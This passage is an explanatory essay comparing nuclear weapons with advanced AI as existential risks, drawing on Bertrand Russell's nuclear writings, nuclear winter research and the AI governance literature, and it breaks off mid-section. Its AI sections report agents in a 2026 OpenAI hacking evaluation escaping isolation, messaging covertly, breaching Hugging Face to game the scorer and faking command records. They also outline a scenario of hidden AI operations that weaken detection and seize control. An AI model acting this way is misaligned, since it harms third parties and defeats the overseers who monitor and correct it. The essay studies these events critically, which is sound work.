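# Nuclear weapons and advanced AI as existential threats: Bertrand Russell's reasoning and the limits of the comparison

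## Nuclear weapons, advanced AI and Bertrand Russell: the background

Nuclear weapons are bombs that draw their energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States used two of them against Japan in August 1945, and less than nine years later it tested one about a thousand times as powerful. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general AI systems of the time and the stronger ones that people expect to follow. Researchers, officials and the heads of AI companies often compare it to nuclear weapons. Both may endanger all of humanity, rival states compete over both, and many proposals for governing AI borrow from the treaties and agencies that governments created to deal with nuclear arms.

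The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) wrote about the nuclear danger from the week Hiroshima was bombed until the end of his life. He began when only one country had the bomb and nobody knew what a war between two nuclear powers would be like, so he had to reason from forecasts, as people now do about AI. In the late 1940s he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war, but by the late 1950s he had changed his mind about the remedy and wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons.

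The worst outcome at issue is an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A war that killed several hundred million people might not be one.

### The bombs, 1938 to 1954

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, works by splitting heavy nuclei. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in nuclei) and found much lighter elements among the products. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every fission causes at least one other, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, groups in Paris and New York had shown by March 1939 that fission releases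 enough neutrons for this. The obstacle was obtaining suitable uranium. Only uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, splits readily with slow neutrons as well as fast ones, while the common form, uranium-238, tends to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. The two forms are chemically identical, so separating them takes a large industrial plant. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls put the critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going, at about five kilograms of pure uranium-235. A second route to a bomb opened in 1941, when a group at Berkeley made plutonium, a new element that also splits and that a reactor can produce from uranium-238.

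The first nuclear test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, with the force of 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (15 to 20 kilotons), and on 9 August it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The United States kept its nuclear monopoly until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test* puts the yield at 22 kilotons, while EBSCO's *First Soviet Nuclear Weapon Test* gives 10 to 20. An American aircraft detected the fallout on 3 September. President Truman told the public on 23 September and soon afterwards approved work on a far more powerful weapon.

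That weapon was the fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, which joins light nuclei together. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, explained where the energy comes from. If a helium atom has a mass of 4, a hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.008, so four hydrogen atoms have a mass of 4.032. When they combine into one helium atom, the surplus, a little under one per cent, turns into energy. The same process heats the sun. It needs temperatures like those inside the sun, which on earth meant using a fission bomb to start it. Russell compared the three stages of the weapon to lighting paper, then wood, then coal. The fission of uranium-235 sets off the fusion of hydrogen, and the heat of fusion then splits a thick outer shell of ordinary uranium, which supplies most of the energy. This uranium is cheap and abundant, but the first bombs could not use it. The United States exploded the first fusion device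 on 1 November 1952, with a yield of 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT), according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). The Soviet Union followed in the late summer of 1953. According to Bowdoin College, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov nicknamed its design the "layer cake".

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a fusion bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb stood on a coral islet, and the explosion threw up huge quantities of radioactive debris. This fallout came down on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The authorities evacuated 236 people from the islands, and one of the crew died that September. American officials blamed a change in the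 wind, and Russell repeated that account in 1961, but a later American government report traced the heavy local fallout to the explosion itself. Bravo made fallout a public issue worldwide, and the protests that followed helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

### Russell and his four phases

Russell was seventy-three in August 1945 and already famous as a logician. In 1901 he had discovered the paradox that bears his name, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. With Alfred North Whitehead he wrote *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), which set out to derive mathematics from logic. He also had a long record of opposing war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell*, he was fined £100 in 1916 for an anti-war pamphlet and lost his post at Trinity College, Cambridge. In 1918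 he went to prison for five months for an anti-war article. He became an earl in 1931, which gave him a seat in the House of Lords, and won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1950.

In *Which Way to Peace?* (1936), Russell argued that governments should stay neutral and individuals should not resist, but he allowed that in other circumstances he would "consider gains and losses" and might find a war worth fighting. The editor Andrew Bone quotes the passage in *Social and Moral Aspects of the War* (Russell and Bone, 2022), which introduces a lecture Russell gave in Pennsylvania in March 1941. Russell supported conciliation through the Munich Agreement of 1938 and even after Germany broke up Czechoslovakia the next spring. He publicly abandoned it in May 1940, when Germany invaded France and the Low Countries. "If I were young enough to fight myself I should do so," he wrote in a *New Statesman*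 note, which the New Zealand Listener reprinted in *The Conversion Of Bertrand Russell* (1940). By the time of the Pennsylvania lecture, he was urging the United States to join the war.

Russell called this position "non-absolute pacifism". Blitz, in *Non-Absolute Pacifism*, describes it as a pacifism that allowed for justified war in exceptional cases, against an enemy opposed to "life as such". It helps explain why Russell's stance on war shifted after 1945. Someone who judges each war largely by its likely results can oppose one, support the next and contemplate a third without changing his principles, if he expects different results from each. Judging wars this way also means that a mistake about the facts can do great damage.

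The philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, divides Russell's nuclear writing into four phases:

- **Discovery, 1945.** In a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November, Russell predicted cheaper and more destructive atomic bombs, a fusion bomb at some later date, and a Soviet bomb within a few years. He called for international control, meaning ownership or supervision of the technology by a body above states.
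- **Anti-Soviet, roughly 1946 to 1948.** Russell proposed a conditional threat of war against the Soviet Union, that is, a demand backed by the announced intention to fight if Moscow refused it.
- **Even-handed, 1949 to 1962.** He blamed both sides for the Cold War and campaigned against the bomb, most famously through the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955. Lackey thinks that his lasting contribution to nuclear strategy belongs here.
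- **Anti-American, 1962 to 1970.** This phase runs from the Cuban missile crisis to Russell's death.

Lackey leaves the last phase out of his analysis, although he is more sympathetic to the arguments of the late books than to the earlier work. He excludes it because he could not tell which essays Russell wrote and which Ralph Schoenman and others had partly or wholly drafted. Anyone who quotes Russell's post-1962 writing on nuclear weapons has the same problem.

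The first two phases are less distinct than their dates suggest. Russell began his first article on the bomb on 9 August 1945 and heard the news of Nagasaki while writing it. The text, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has published with notes, already contains both lines of thought. "Either war or civilization must end", he wrote, and he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make the new bombs. He thought this Utopian, and in the next paragraphs he considered whether the United States might impose disarmament by force while its lead lasted. Lackey himself cites a magazine article of October 1945, five weeks before the speech to the Lords, in which Russell was ready to go to war if the Soviet Union refused to join a new confederation. Russell wanted a single authority over the bomb from the start, but he changed his mind more than once about how to get it.

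### Advanced AI and the 2023 statement

Developers build an AI system by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. Anyone who has the finished numbers, called the model weights, can copy them like any other file. The chips and the processing they do are called compute. In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan, use software and correct their own mistakes, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. People fear such systems partly because the methods for making them do only what their developers intend, and for noticing when they do something else, remain imperfect. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025)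 lists several dangers that in his view resemble nuclear ones, including autonomous agents that act against human intentions and people who use AI to design pathogens or mount cyberattacks. He also describes a more radical worry, that AI systems might improve themselves in a loop until no one can control them. Such a process would end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work.

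Many leading figures in AI have endorsed the comparison with nuclear war, at least as a ranking of priorities. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta had signed.

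The sentence commits its signatories to less than the press release's headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". Someone could sign it while thinking extinction from AI very unlikely, if they thought the stakes high enough to justify the effort. The sentence gives no probability, doesn't explain how extinction would happen and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further in the same release. He said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and he argued from history that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

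### Arguing from the nuclear case

In an argument from historical analogy, two cases share certain features, and something else was true of the earlier case, for instance that a policy failed. The conclusion is that something similar will probably be true of the later case. The number of shared features matters less than whether they produced the result. If they did, and nothing in the later case would block the same cause, the argument can be good even when the two cases look very different.

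*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concludes that an AI laboratory with equally good security would still leak its key ideas, that rivals would stay close behind, and that developers therefore should not leave safety research until just before they achieve powerful AI. This argument requires only that ideas spread and that rivals badly want them, and both seem at least as true of AI as of nuclear weapons. By contrast, the claim that inspectors could count AI systems because they have counted missiles depends heavily on the physical nature of missiles, whereas model weights are computer files.

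Nuclear weapons are also only one possible comparison for advanced AI. Makrehchi considers the Industrial Revolution and the computing revolutions since the 1970s as well, and each comparison suggests a different policy. People who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution will worry about wages and retraining and expect institutions to adapt in time, while those who compare it to the bomb will worry about irreversible errors. Makrehchi accepts all three comparisons and is reassured that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval. This is limited reassurance, because people can only look back on upheavals that civilisation survived.

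Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the fullest survey of how scholars use the nuclear comparison, covering 43 works. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language works that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendation, and those that only proposed applying existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

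These rules exclude critics who reject the comparison in general terms and recommend nothing, so the 43 works come largely from people who already thought the comparison worth making. The survey is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the right answers.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first group covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. Secrecy is a contested subject in this group. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research from publication, had at best limited or ambiguous success, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy damages both deliberation inside organisations and trust between states. The second group covers rivalry between states, including arms races and deterrence (preventing an act by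 making its expected consequences too severe). The third covers possible models for international institutions, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Most of these authors stress how poorly the IAEA model fits, and the difficulty they keep returning to is verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

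The fourth group concerns safety regulation within a country, with precedents from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. Some papers propose that developers prove in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as the operators of nuclear plants must. Others examine nuclear liability law, which typically makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps the damages and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Still others propose that AI companies decide beforehand which mishaps they must report. Hatz finds this the most hopeful part of the literature, understandably, because a regulator can license a power station, inspect it and shut it down without a rival state's permission. The nuclear analogy therefore covers the quite different histories of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and success in one is little reason to expect success in the other.

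Critics of the comparison point to many differences. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, and progress is fast and hard to predict. There is also no agreement about the danger comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they count mainly against copying nuclear policies wholesale. She adds that scholars use the comparison in three other ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

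Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can serve three purposes. The first is to supply concepts. Decades of work on deterrence, stability and arms control have produced a vocabulary for how rivals behave when the stakes are very high, and it can be applied to AI competition even where the answers differ. The second is to supply warnings, which can come from differences between the two cases, such as when an inspection method that worked for warheads would fail for software. The third is to widen the range of policies that people will take seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned and run all dangerous atomic activities. The plan failed, but a government that proposes something equally ambitious for AI can point out that a great power once did the same.

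These uses of the comparison carry different weight as evidence. A borrowed concept can be clear and still describe AI badly. A warning based on a difference between nuclear weapons and AI gets most of its support from facts about AI, and the nuclear history is mainly a reason to ask the question. The Baruch Plan shows that governments can propose a scheme for international control, but not that they can agree on one or make it work.

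Hatz also reports two cautions from the scholars she surveyed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased. One example isn't enough to tell whether a pattern is a general rule or an accident. Ord adds that we can't observe how history would have gone under different conditions. People have credited deterrence, treaties, individual good judgement and luck for the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without one of these to see whether it mattered.

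## What kind of catastrophe each technology threatens

People who call a technology a threat to humanity may mean that it could kill millions, that it could end civilisation, or that it could end the species. Each claim needs different evidence. Hiroshima was enough to prove that atomic bombs can kill on a huge scale. To show that a war could end civilisation, someone has to explain why the survivors couldn't keep farms, hospitals and governments going. To show that it could end the species, they have to explain how everyone would die, including people on remote islands far from any target. Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but the collapse of civilisation is one only if the survivors never recover.

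Russell argued for collapse in 1945 and for extinction from the mid-1950s.

### Russell's speech to the House of Lords

Russell had spoken in the Lords only once before when he rose on 28 November 1945. He asked whether a scientific society could go on existing or must destroy itself. Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, prints the speech in full. He did not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

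1. Atomic bombs will soon become much cheaper and much more destructive, and fusion bombs may follow.
2. The American monopoly will last only a few years.
3. Great wars will go on happening unless governments abolish war altogether. It isn't enough to make war rare.
4. Bans on paper will not keep the bomb out of a great war. Nobody can enforce them, and a state that is seriously thinking of war loses more by obeying a ban than by breaking it.
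5. Therefore either war stops or civilised mankind does.

Russell gave reasons for his claims about weapons and bans, but he assumed that great wars would recur, and history gave him little cause to doubt it. The speaker just before him had suggested that atomic bombs might make nations polite. He recalled a story that Texas had once been the most courteous state in the Union because every gentleman in the saloon had a gun and shot well. Still, he thought this too big a risk to take. Russell did not address this possibility, which is the obvious gap in his argument. If fear of the bomb kept the great powers from fighting, he could be right about everything to do with the weapons and still be wrong that governments must abolish war to survive. Whether fear could prevent war for centuries rather than decades is a question about probability.

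Russell's remedy was an international body that would be the only holder of atomic weapons and strong enough to fight a great power. Governments would first have to want such a body, but once it existed he expected political habits to form around it and sustain it. He had little hope that the United Nations, as it then stood, could fill this role. The two printed versions of the speech differ on this point. In Hansard he sees no "advantage" in making the United Nations the repository, while in the text he reprinted in 1961 he sees no "alternative" to it. In the next sentence he doubts that there is much hope in the proposal, which fits either version.

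When Russell stated his conclusion carefully in his speech to the Lords, he predicted survivors, "a few people in outlying districts" who had lost the traditions of civilisation and were too unscientific to make the weapons. Another remark in the speech sounds like a prediction of extinction: if man failed to solve the problem, he would "drop out" and the planet might be happier without him. Russell also mentioned the physicist Mark Oliphant's suggestion that an attacker could spray a countryside with radioactive products and kill every living thing in it, down to the insects, but that would affect a wide area, not the whole earth. Russell did not say whether the survivors' descendants might recover. If they rebuilt science, they would presumably rediscover the bomb and face the same choice.

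### From ruined cities to extinction

The hydrogen bomb changed Russell's view of the danger to outlying districts. The atomic bomb could destroy cities, he wrote in *Has Man a Future?*, but it could not exterminate thinly spread rural populations. Fallout from the new weapon could reach them, because winds carried it around the world. Where it fell, it caused fatal diseases and poisoned water, vegetables and meat, so people whom no government had reason to bomb might die too. Human extinction became the theme of his 1954 broadcast "Man's Peril" and of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto the next year.

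The official estimates that Russell quoted were appalling but fell short of extinction. In 1958 the American Secretary of Defence, summarising a Pentagon report, put the deaths in a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact at 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in Western Europe and Britain. Two years earlier a Senate subcommittee had asked Lieutenant-General James Gavin, the army's head of research, what an all-out American attack on Russia would do. He said that planners expected several hundred million deaths, and that where they occurred would depend on the wind. Most would be in the Soviet Union if it blew to the south-east, with some in Japan and perhaps the Philippines, but if it blew the other way they would extend well into the territory of America's allies in Western Europe.

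Nearly three billion people were alive in 1958, and most of them lived outside these regions. For humanity to go extinct, fallout would have had to kill nearly everyone in Africa, South America and most of Asia, in addition to the deaths in the Pentagon's figures.

Russell and the American strategist Herman Kahn also disagreed about survival inside the target countries. In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn wanted the United States to spend thirty billion dollars on civil defence and argued that deep shelters could save a large part of the population. Russell thought Kahn's reasons did not stand up to examination. He preferred the physicist John Fowler's estimate that a resourceful family on the edge of the fallout might live through the first weeks in a basement. He considered even this optimistic, since the family would come out to poisoned food, no transport, wrecked hospitals and very few doctors.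 He also expected many survivors, perhaps most, to go insane, though this was guesswork. His worry about food and transport has more support, because later researchers concluded that a nuclear war might kill more people by hunger than by blast, fire and radiation together.

### Nuclear winter

Russell died in 1970, before anyone had worked out how this could happen. According to Physics Today, Soviet and American scientists learned only in the early 1980s that smoke from the fires after a nuclear attack could block enough sunlight to push surface temperatures below freezing. If the fires in a burning city merge into a firestorm, the hot air can lift their soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. The soot then spreads around the globe and shades the ground for years, causing crops to fail even in countries that were not bombed.

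Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this research, reports abrupt cooling in both hemispheres that begins within weeks and is deepest two to three years after the war. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, estimated what such cooling would do to crops, livestock and fisheries. They considered wars that produced 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot and found that more than 5 million tonnes would cause mass food shortages in almost all countries. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, nearly all by starvation. These totals assume that international food trade would stop.

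The numbers depend heavily on the soot, and the critics have a case on this point. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, simulated a regional war with a hundred small bombs and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate seriously. The two camps disagree about how much of a modern city would burn and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* adds that the laboratory's data and code are hard to obtain, so independent researchers can't reproduce its calculations. That is a good reason to put less weight on the Los Alamos result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. A study of a hundred small bombs also settles little about a war between countries with thousands of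 much larger ones. Robock said in Truthout's *Scientists Warn Nuclear War Would Make the World Colder, Darker and Hungrier* that American and Russian arsenals, though much smaller than in the Cold War, could still produce a nuclear winter.

Nine states now hold roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, so researchers also study smaller wars. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) asked experts whether scientists make the use of nuclear weapons more likely when they describe a limited exchange that would not cause nuclear winter. It also asked whether such a war is possible, given how easily a limited exchange might escalate.

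Some writers go well beyond the famine estimates. *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate*, a 2025 essay in The Wall Street Journal, says that nuclear winter would destroy civilisation "beyond repair within months or years". The famine research can't establish that. Five billion deaths would be by far the worst event in human history, but at least a billion people would survive. Whether they could maintain or rebuild an industrial society depends on trade, government and technical knowledge, which climate and crop models don't cover.

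A large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people even if the Los Alamos findings on soot are right. There is a serious but disputed case that it would also bring down civilisation across much of the world, and a weak case that it would cause human extinction. Russell's 1945 picture of scattered survivors fits this evidence better than his later warnings about the end of the species.

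### How AI could cause a catastrophe

AI has no counterpart to the soot calculation. Researchers can't compute a death toll from a number of AI systems, and they don't agree on how a catastrophe would happen. Most of their scenarios involve deliberate misuse, a loss of control over AI systems, or a gradual loss of human influence.

Misuse is the most familiar of these, because people remain the culprits. An overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines it as danger from human decisions and actions, as opposed to a takeover by a power-seeking AI. The overview covers eight weapons technologies that AI might improve. Biological weapons and cyberattacks look most urgent, because much of the work is done in software, the possible damage is great and AI makes them easier to obtain. Autonomous drones and automated military command come later on the list, and advanced nuclear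 arms later still. Nuclear war and AI catastrophe may not be separate dangers, since an AI system in a government's chain of command could help start an ordinary nuclear war.

A loss of control would mean that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that has aims its developers did not intend. The system might then kill people or merely keep them from deciding anything important.

In the gradual case, people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less, and ordinary people lose the leverage that kept institutions responsive to them. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and there may be no clear moment when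 control is lost.

AI could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Toby Ord, for example, counts both an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes. The number of dead is a reasonable first measure of how bad a nuclear war would be, because such a war does its harm by killing and destroying, but it would miss some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

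### Instruments and agents: the Hugging Face break-in

Viscount Maugham, a lawyer who spoke straight after Russell in 1945, thought the law could deal with the bomb. Nobody can make one "by mistake", he argued, so the world can outlaw bomb-making and threaten anyone who does it with reprisals. His point also holds for the use of bombs. Officers can misread a radar screen and a president can misjudge an enemy, but a warhead makes no plans of its own, so controlling it means controlling the people who hold it.

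Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, and its developers can mistakenly build one that chooses steps they would have forbidden. This is the most important difference between the two technologies, and the best-documented example so far is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck left messages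 for one another in the directory names of a shared software store, and they exploited the same store to get internet access.

Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research went to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers hand over unrelated data, and soon they were running their own commands on those servers. By the morning of 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Hugging Face locked them out on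 13 July.

Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a way to work out the flag, or answer, for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR found that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they had, and the attack gained them nothing.

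OpenAI's emphasis is somewhat different. It calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. METR's account of the motive rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. This evidence is unusually direct, but the three investigators could not read it all in six days, so they relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

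The agents attacked Hugging Face deliberately, though no human had picked it as a target. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test because the results would help the others. Another hesitated over unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident. Maugham's legal remedy would do little here, since no human had decided to do what the law would punish.

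Still, the case doesn't show that AI systems want power. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing a test. They pursued a warped version of that goal, and sought access and credentials as means to it. In June, before the attack, a METR (2026) progress report had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but METR knew of none taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July transcripts do not clearly contradict this. At least 96 of them contain faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. But the fakes investigators found were small tests of a way to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

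The investigation also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It covered events only up to 13 July, although agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems until the 19th. The incident is solid evidence that AI agents can choose harmful means that nobody asked for and cooperate in using them, but much weaker evidence that they would fight to stay in control of anything.

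### Sudden or slow

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that fears of this kind lean too heavily on the image of nuclear war. They object to the 2023 statement on extinction because it compares AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. That comparison, they say, dates from the early Cold War and encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They suggest a better model is nuclear winter, a disruption to global systems whose effects cascade in complex and uncertain ways. They say this kind of disruption has already begun, with AI-written disinformation, algorithms that polarise their users and fake media that undermine a shared sense of reality.

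A catastrophe can come through the breakdown of systems on which everyone depends, as the famine research illustrates well. But nuclear winter is an odd model for slow harm. The cooling would begin within weeks of a war that particular people had decided to fight, while polarisation builds up over years and has many causes besides AI. Most of the steps by which disinformation might end civilisation also still need to be argued for.

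People who expect an abrupt loss of control imagine a different sequence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Agents inside an AI company set up an operation hidden from the company. They recruit newer and more capable models to it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect controls how the next systems are built. By then governments and armies may depend on those systems too, and the agents can seize power by force. Cotra thought in August 2026 that AI agents would probably be able to establish such an operation within six months. She wrote that, compared with the cheating developers had seen half a year earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover.

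That percentage is a personal judgement, not a measurement. A commenter on her essay explained the behaviour more simply, saying that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it. This explanation fits the July evidence well but offers limited reassurance, because an agent that hides things from a scorer to complete a task could hide things from its developers for the same reason. Cotra concedes that the July agents did little to hide what they were doing, and thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool people.

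The takeover in Cotra's scenario would be sudden, but it would follow months or years in which people gave up oversight in small steps, much as in the gradual route. She differs from Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack mainly on whether there will be visible damage while people can still respond. People can already study disinformation and polarisation, but a competent hidden operation would give no sign. Cotra doubts that the world will get another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack.

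### What people would give up

A warhead is used to threaten or kill people. A government that scraps one may lose some security, but nobody loses a medicine or a job. AI, by contrast, has uses across the whole economy, and Makrehchi expects it to bring the cost of many mental tasks, such as translation and drafting, close to zero.

Nuclear energy also has peaceful uses, and in 1945 it was not obvious that anyone could separate them from the military ones. The peer who told the story about Texas expected that a country with an atomic industry could turn it to war with only slight changes. There turned out to be a fairly clear line between the two uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has therefore been able to make nuclear energy arrangements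 with nearly fifty countries while trying to keep them from building weapons. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI. The system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and one that writes a company's emails could write propaganda just as well.

Russell could therefore call for the abolition of the bomb without asking anyone to give up electricity. A ban on advanced AI would remove the danger but also deprive people of the research and cheaper services, and this loss would grow as the systems improved. Governments could limit only the most capable systems, but people also expect the most from those systems.

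## How likely is catastrophe? Russell's forecasts and the arithmetic of repeated risk

Fear of the bomb could prevent a great war in almost every year and still fail once in a century. Russell thought it would fail sooner than that. Many of his forecasts came with exact or approximate dates, so we can check them against what happened. He was very good at predicting which weapons scientists could build, but much too pessimistic about what governments would do with them.

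### Russell's record

In November 1945, Russell told the Lords to expect cheaper bombs, a fusion bomb and a Soviet bomb "within a few years", and all three predictions came true. Lackey compares them with what better-placed people believed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected no Soviet bomb before 1965, if ever, but it came in less than four years. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought a fusion bomb would take decades of research, but the United States exploded a fusion device seven years after Russell spoke.

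Lackey calls this success remarkable, but Russell was not alone. In June 1945 seven scientists who had worked on the bomb sent the American Secretary of War a warning now known as the Franck Report. They thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. Russell had not seen the report when he spoke, but he correctly sided with the physicists against the generals.

His later technical forecasts were less accurate. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell correctly expected China to have the bomb before long, and China tested one in 1964. He also expected "a very great many Powers" to have it eventually, but only nine do so far. He thought manned satellites carrying hydrogen bombs might arrive fairly soon, but nobody launched any, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit.

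Russell was right about war at first. He told the Lords not to expect a great war within ten years, and none came, unless Korea counts. He later became much more pessimistic. The historian E. P. Thompson recalled in a lecture, *From protest to survival* (Thompson, 1986), that in 1957 Russell had called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty. At a London rally in October 1961, Russell warned the crowd that it would take luck for any of them to survive another year. When Playboy's interviewer reminded him of this in an interview published in March 1963, he replied that the world had been extremely lucky, and that the human race might well be extinct by the end of the century. "Speaking as a mathematician", he put the odds at "about three to one against survival".

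Russell showed no calculation, and it is hard to see what he could have calculated. In *Accidental War*, a Cold War article in the New Left Review, Goldstein and Miller thought it impossible to quantify the chances of human error, mechanical failure or political misunderstanding. They still expected the probability of accidental war to grow as fast as the arsenals, a strong claim given that nobody can measure that probability.

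Many respectable people were as pessimistic as Russell. In his New Statesman article *Civil disobedience* (Russell, 1961), he quoted the American defence expert Oskar Morgenstern, who thought thermonuclear war significantly more likely than not, and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who said it was certain that "some of those bombs are going off" within ten years.

Russell soon revised part of his view. In a speech he wrote in March 1964, he concluded from the Cuban crisis that governments were prepared to avoid nuclear war, though the risk of war by accident or misinformation remained. The journal *Russell* later printed the speech with his corrections as *The Cold War and the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation* (Russell, 1995). Russell's secretary, Ralph Schoenman, suggested points for it, but the editor compared these with Russell's handwritten responses and judged that Russell still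 controlled policy.

### A small risk taken many times

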